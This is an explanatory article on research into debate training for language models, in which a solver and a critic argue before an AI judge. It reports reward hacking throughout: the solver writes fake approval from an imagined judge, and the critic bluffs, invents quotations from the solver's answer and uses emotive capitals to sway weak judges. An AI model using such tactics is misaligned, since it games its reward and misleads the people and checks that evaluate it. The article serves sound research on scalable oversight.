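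In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the afternoon's typing. Alice answered 2⁷, or 128, because any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile. She assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first in the afternoon, but the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be missing, giving k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up for every possible pile gives 704 orders.

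Alice followed her argument with a long passage in which an imaginary Bob found no flaws and an imaginary judge called it an easy win. The real judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer. A critic could have refuted it with one sentence about letter 9.

Tricks like this may be easier to learn than mathematics because the same trick works on many problems. When the researchers rewarded true answers, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. When they rewarded the judge's approval, that gap was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many different questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. So a model may learn a general method for writing weak arguments before it learns to write strong ones, even if both take equally long to write.

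The researchers also tried two simpler remedies, and both failed. When they showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and asked which was better, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. Having her write solutions in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline. Comparing two texts had helped the judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, but those texts defended opposite answers with different evidence. Two solutions by the same model may contain the same mistake and differ mainly in style.

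### What the critic learned

Alice stopped impersonating the judge when Bob was there to criticise her, although she still took shortcuts. Bob mainly learned to point out steps that she had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge, and to quibble about the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

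The scoring explains why Bob kept making weak objections. He receives nothing if he concedes and all eight votes go to Alice, but 0.125 if a quibble wins a single vote. He loses nothing when a weak objection fails, whereas a debater under Demski's rule loses points when the opponent refutes an objection. Early in training Bob often conceded, but later he rarely did. He ended up behaving the same way under two different prompts, one telling him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and the other telling him to present the strongest evidence against Alice.

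Some of Bob's arguments were strong. In one problem, two sums that depend on three positive numbers add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible product of the sums. Alice showed that one sum couldn't be less than about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that value. Bob pointed out that no three positive numbers produce it, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. Alice's answer of about 15.86 was close to the true minimum of about 15.97, so a judge who checked only whether her answer looked plausible would have missed the mistake.

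Other criticisms were bluffs. When Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a case in which one term is zero. She had considered that case separately and rejected it for a good reason. The judge redid the calculation and dismissed the objection. In this experiment, weak criticisms often failed, even when Bob presented them as decisive, because the judge could check the mathematics.

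In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe Bob's style as apparent judge hacking. He used bold type and capitals, and insisted that the judge had to reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

They accept some misleading criticism, because developers would use only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may lie as long as his lies help to make Alice's solutions correct. That is reasonable unless his lies reliably discredit one kind of correct solution, which Alice would then learn to avoid.

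### Why the critic needed a word limit

The results above depend on limiting Bob's criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms became much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge seemed to take length as a sign of a serious fault. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, because the judge rejected nearly everything, which gave her little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

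Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to moving second. Having read Alice's solution, he can fit his criticism to it, whereas she has to prepare for every criticism he might choose. Suppose that 20 kinds of misleading objection can sway the judge, and that a solution has a 10% chance of leaving an opening for each kind, independently of the others. A critic who had to choose an objection before reading the solution would succeed 10% of the time, but one who read it first would find at least one opening 88% of the time. In the two-turn version, Bob also has the last word, so Alice can't answer even an obviously false accusation.

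Moving second also helps an honest critic, because it lets Bob find the one step that fails. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the format is deliberately hard on Alice, since she has to write a solution that survives any objection he raises. The word limit reduces what Bob can gain from length but still lets him respond to her solution.

The word limit applies only to what the judge sees, so it doesn't stop Bob from searching privately for the objection that the judge overrates most. A cap on submissions under the maximum rule has the same weakness. Training gave similar results under all three limits, except that at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Alice's accuracy remained stable even then.

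A short limit does little harm when an error is in one place. The flaws in the letters problem and the smallest-product problem can both be explained easily in 100 words. This agrees with the theoretical result that a judge needs to read very little if the critic can point to the faulty step. The limit does more harm when an error takes a page to explain, or when an objection looks like a quibble but is fatal and Bob has no room to say why. He may then lose to a wrong solution, and a loud accusation might be the best use of his 150 words. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want to find other ways of balancing the game.

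### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most of the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

With this judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Even his valid criticisms were mostly about her copying errors. The judge was easy to sway, and its verdicts became less reliable much faster than the normal judge's had.

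The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when Alice could rebut Bob's criticism in a third turn. They were less reliable with only the criticism and least reliable with neither, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge had without one. A rebuttal is especially useful against an invented quotation, because Alice can say that she never wrote it and even a weak judge can check her solution.

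Rebuttal also helps against vague suspicion. On one problem that Alice had solved correctly, Bob told the judge to look carefully at her use of calculus but didn't say that anything was wrong with it, so there was no claim to refute. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and explained what she had used it for, and the judge accepted her answer. Over the course of training, however, Alice also began using capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals.

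In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Similarly, later speeches barely helped the smallest judge tested by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may matter mainly when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't check the bluff on its own.

Another experiment tested whether Alice would find it easier to defend a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers instructed her to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she obeyed, often clumsily, and in one case she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win, which is evidence against the idea that weak arguments are always the easiest route to reward. However, Alice also learned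 to ignore the instruction when she had no critic and faced the weakened judge, and she later learned to fool that judge. Instructing a model to deceive is also a much milder test than using one that has learned to deceive.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained models on a similar game. The generator in that game also became more accurate. With a weak judge, it did better than a generator trained without a critic but worse than one trained on true answers. However, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

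The generator could still learn from such a judge because training compared the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average over eight attempts. Spurious criticism therefore does little harm as long as right solutions still score higher than wrong ones. The same applies to Arcadia Alignment's critics, which had to attack every solution.

The two projects differ in many ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
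|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave the model room to improve | An easier set, which the model could mostly solve already |
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words for criticisms and rebuttals | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last speaker | The critic, or the generator if there is a rebuttal | The critic |

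Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells and colleagues had to shorten their model's reasoning artificially because the model would otherwise have had little left to learn. That could explain some of the difference, but the length limits look at least as important. Google DeepMind's own critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no length limit, and it bluffed constantly when the judge was weak. The projects therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both found that critics exploit judges, and Kenton and colleagues found conditions under which this did little harm. Wells and colleagues illustrated their results with one run of each setup and had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts, so small differences in their results mean little.

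Some changes to the rules might reduce the critic's advantage. Both sides could write their final statements simultaneously, or the critic could lose many points when the generator exposes a spurious objection. It isn't clear whether such changes would make debate robust or only lead critics to find subtler tricks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a prover-estimator game, which has more elaborate rules. They report that the incentives were still misaligned, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

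Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the generator and critic have to train together. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest otherwise, since selecting the most damaging criticism added little. But the generators in that experiment didn't learn either, so they couldn't adapt to a fixed critic.

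### Correct answers and strong arguments

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Alice wins if her final answer is correct, whatever her reasoning, so a weak argument for a right answer is supposed to win. If Bob proves that one of her steps is wrong, the judge still has to find out whether her answer happens to be right, which may mean solving the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues point out that this makes judging much harder than locating an error, and gives up some of debate's theoretical advantage. The rule also means that Alice's higher accuracy doesn't show that her arguments became stronger. The researchers looked for tactics in the transcripts, with some automated help, but they didn't measure how well each argument supported its conclusion.

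Bluffs are also unusually easy to catch in mathematics, because the judge can redo a calculation. A judge of a research plan or a piece of advice often has no similar check, and may find it much harder to tell a plausible weak argument from a strong one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks by using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth, though that model could share some of the weaker judge's mistakes. All the training runs also used the same judge model, in its normal or weakened form, and it came from the same family as the debaters. Human judges, or a model from another developer, might be misled by different arguments.

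Another experiment tested Bob's ability to recognize correct solutions separately from his ability to persuade the judge. The researchers froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the true answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether her solutions were right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. Either way, a critic who can tell that a solution is wrong may still have trouble persuading the judge, which is the only thing a debate rewards him for.
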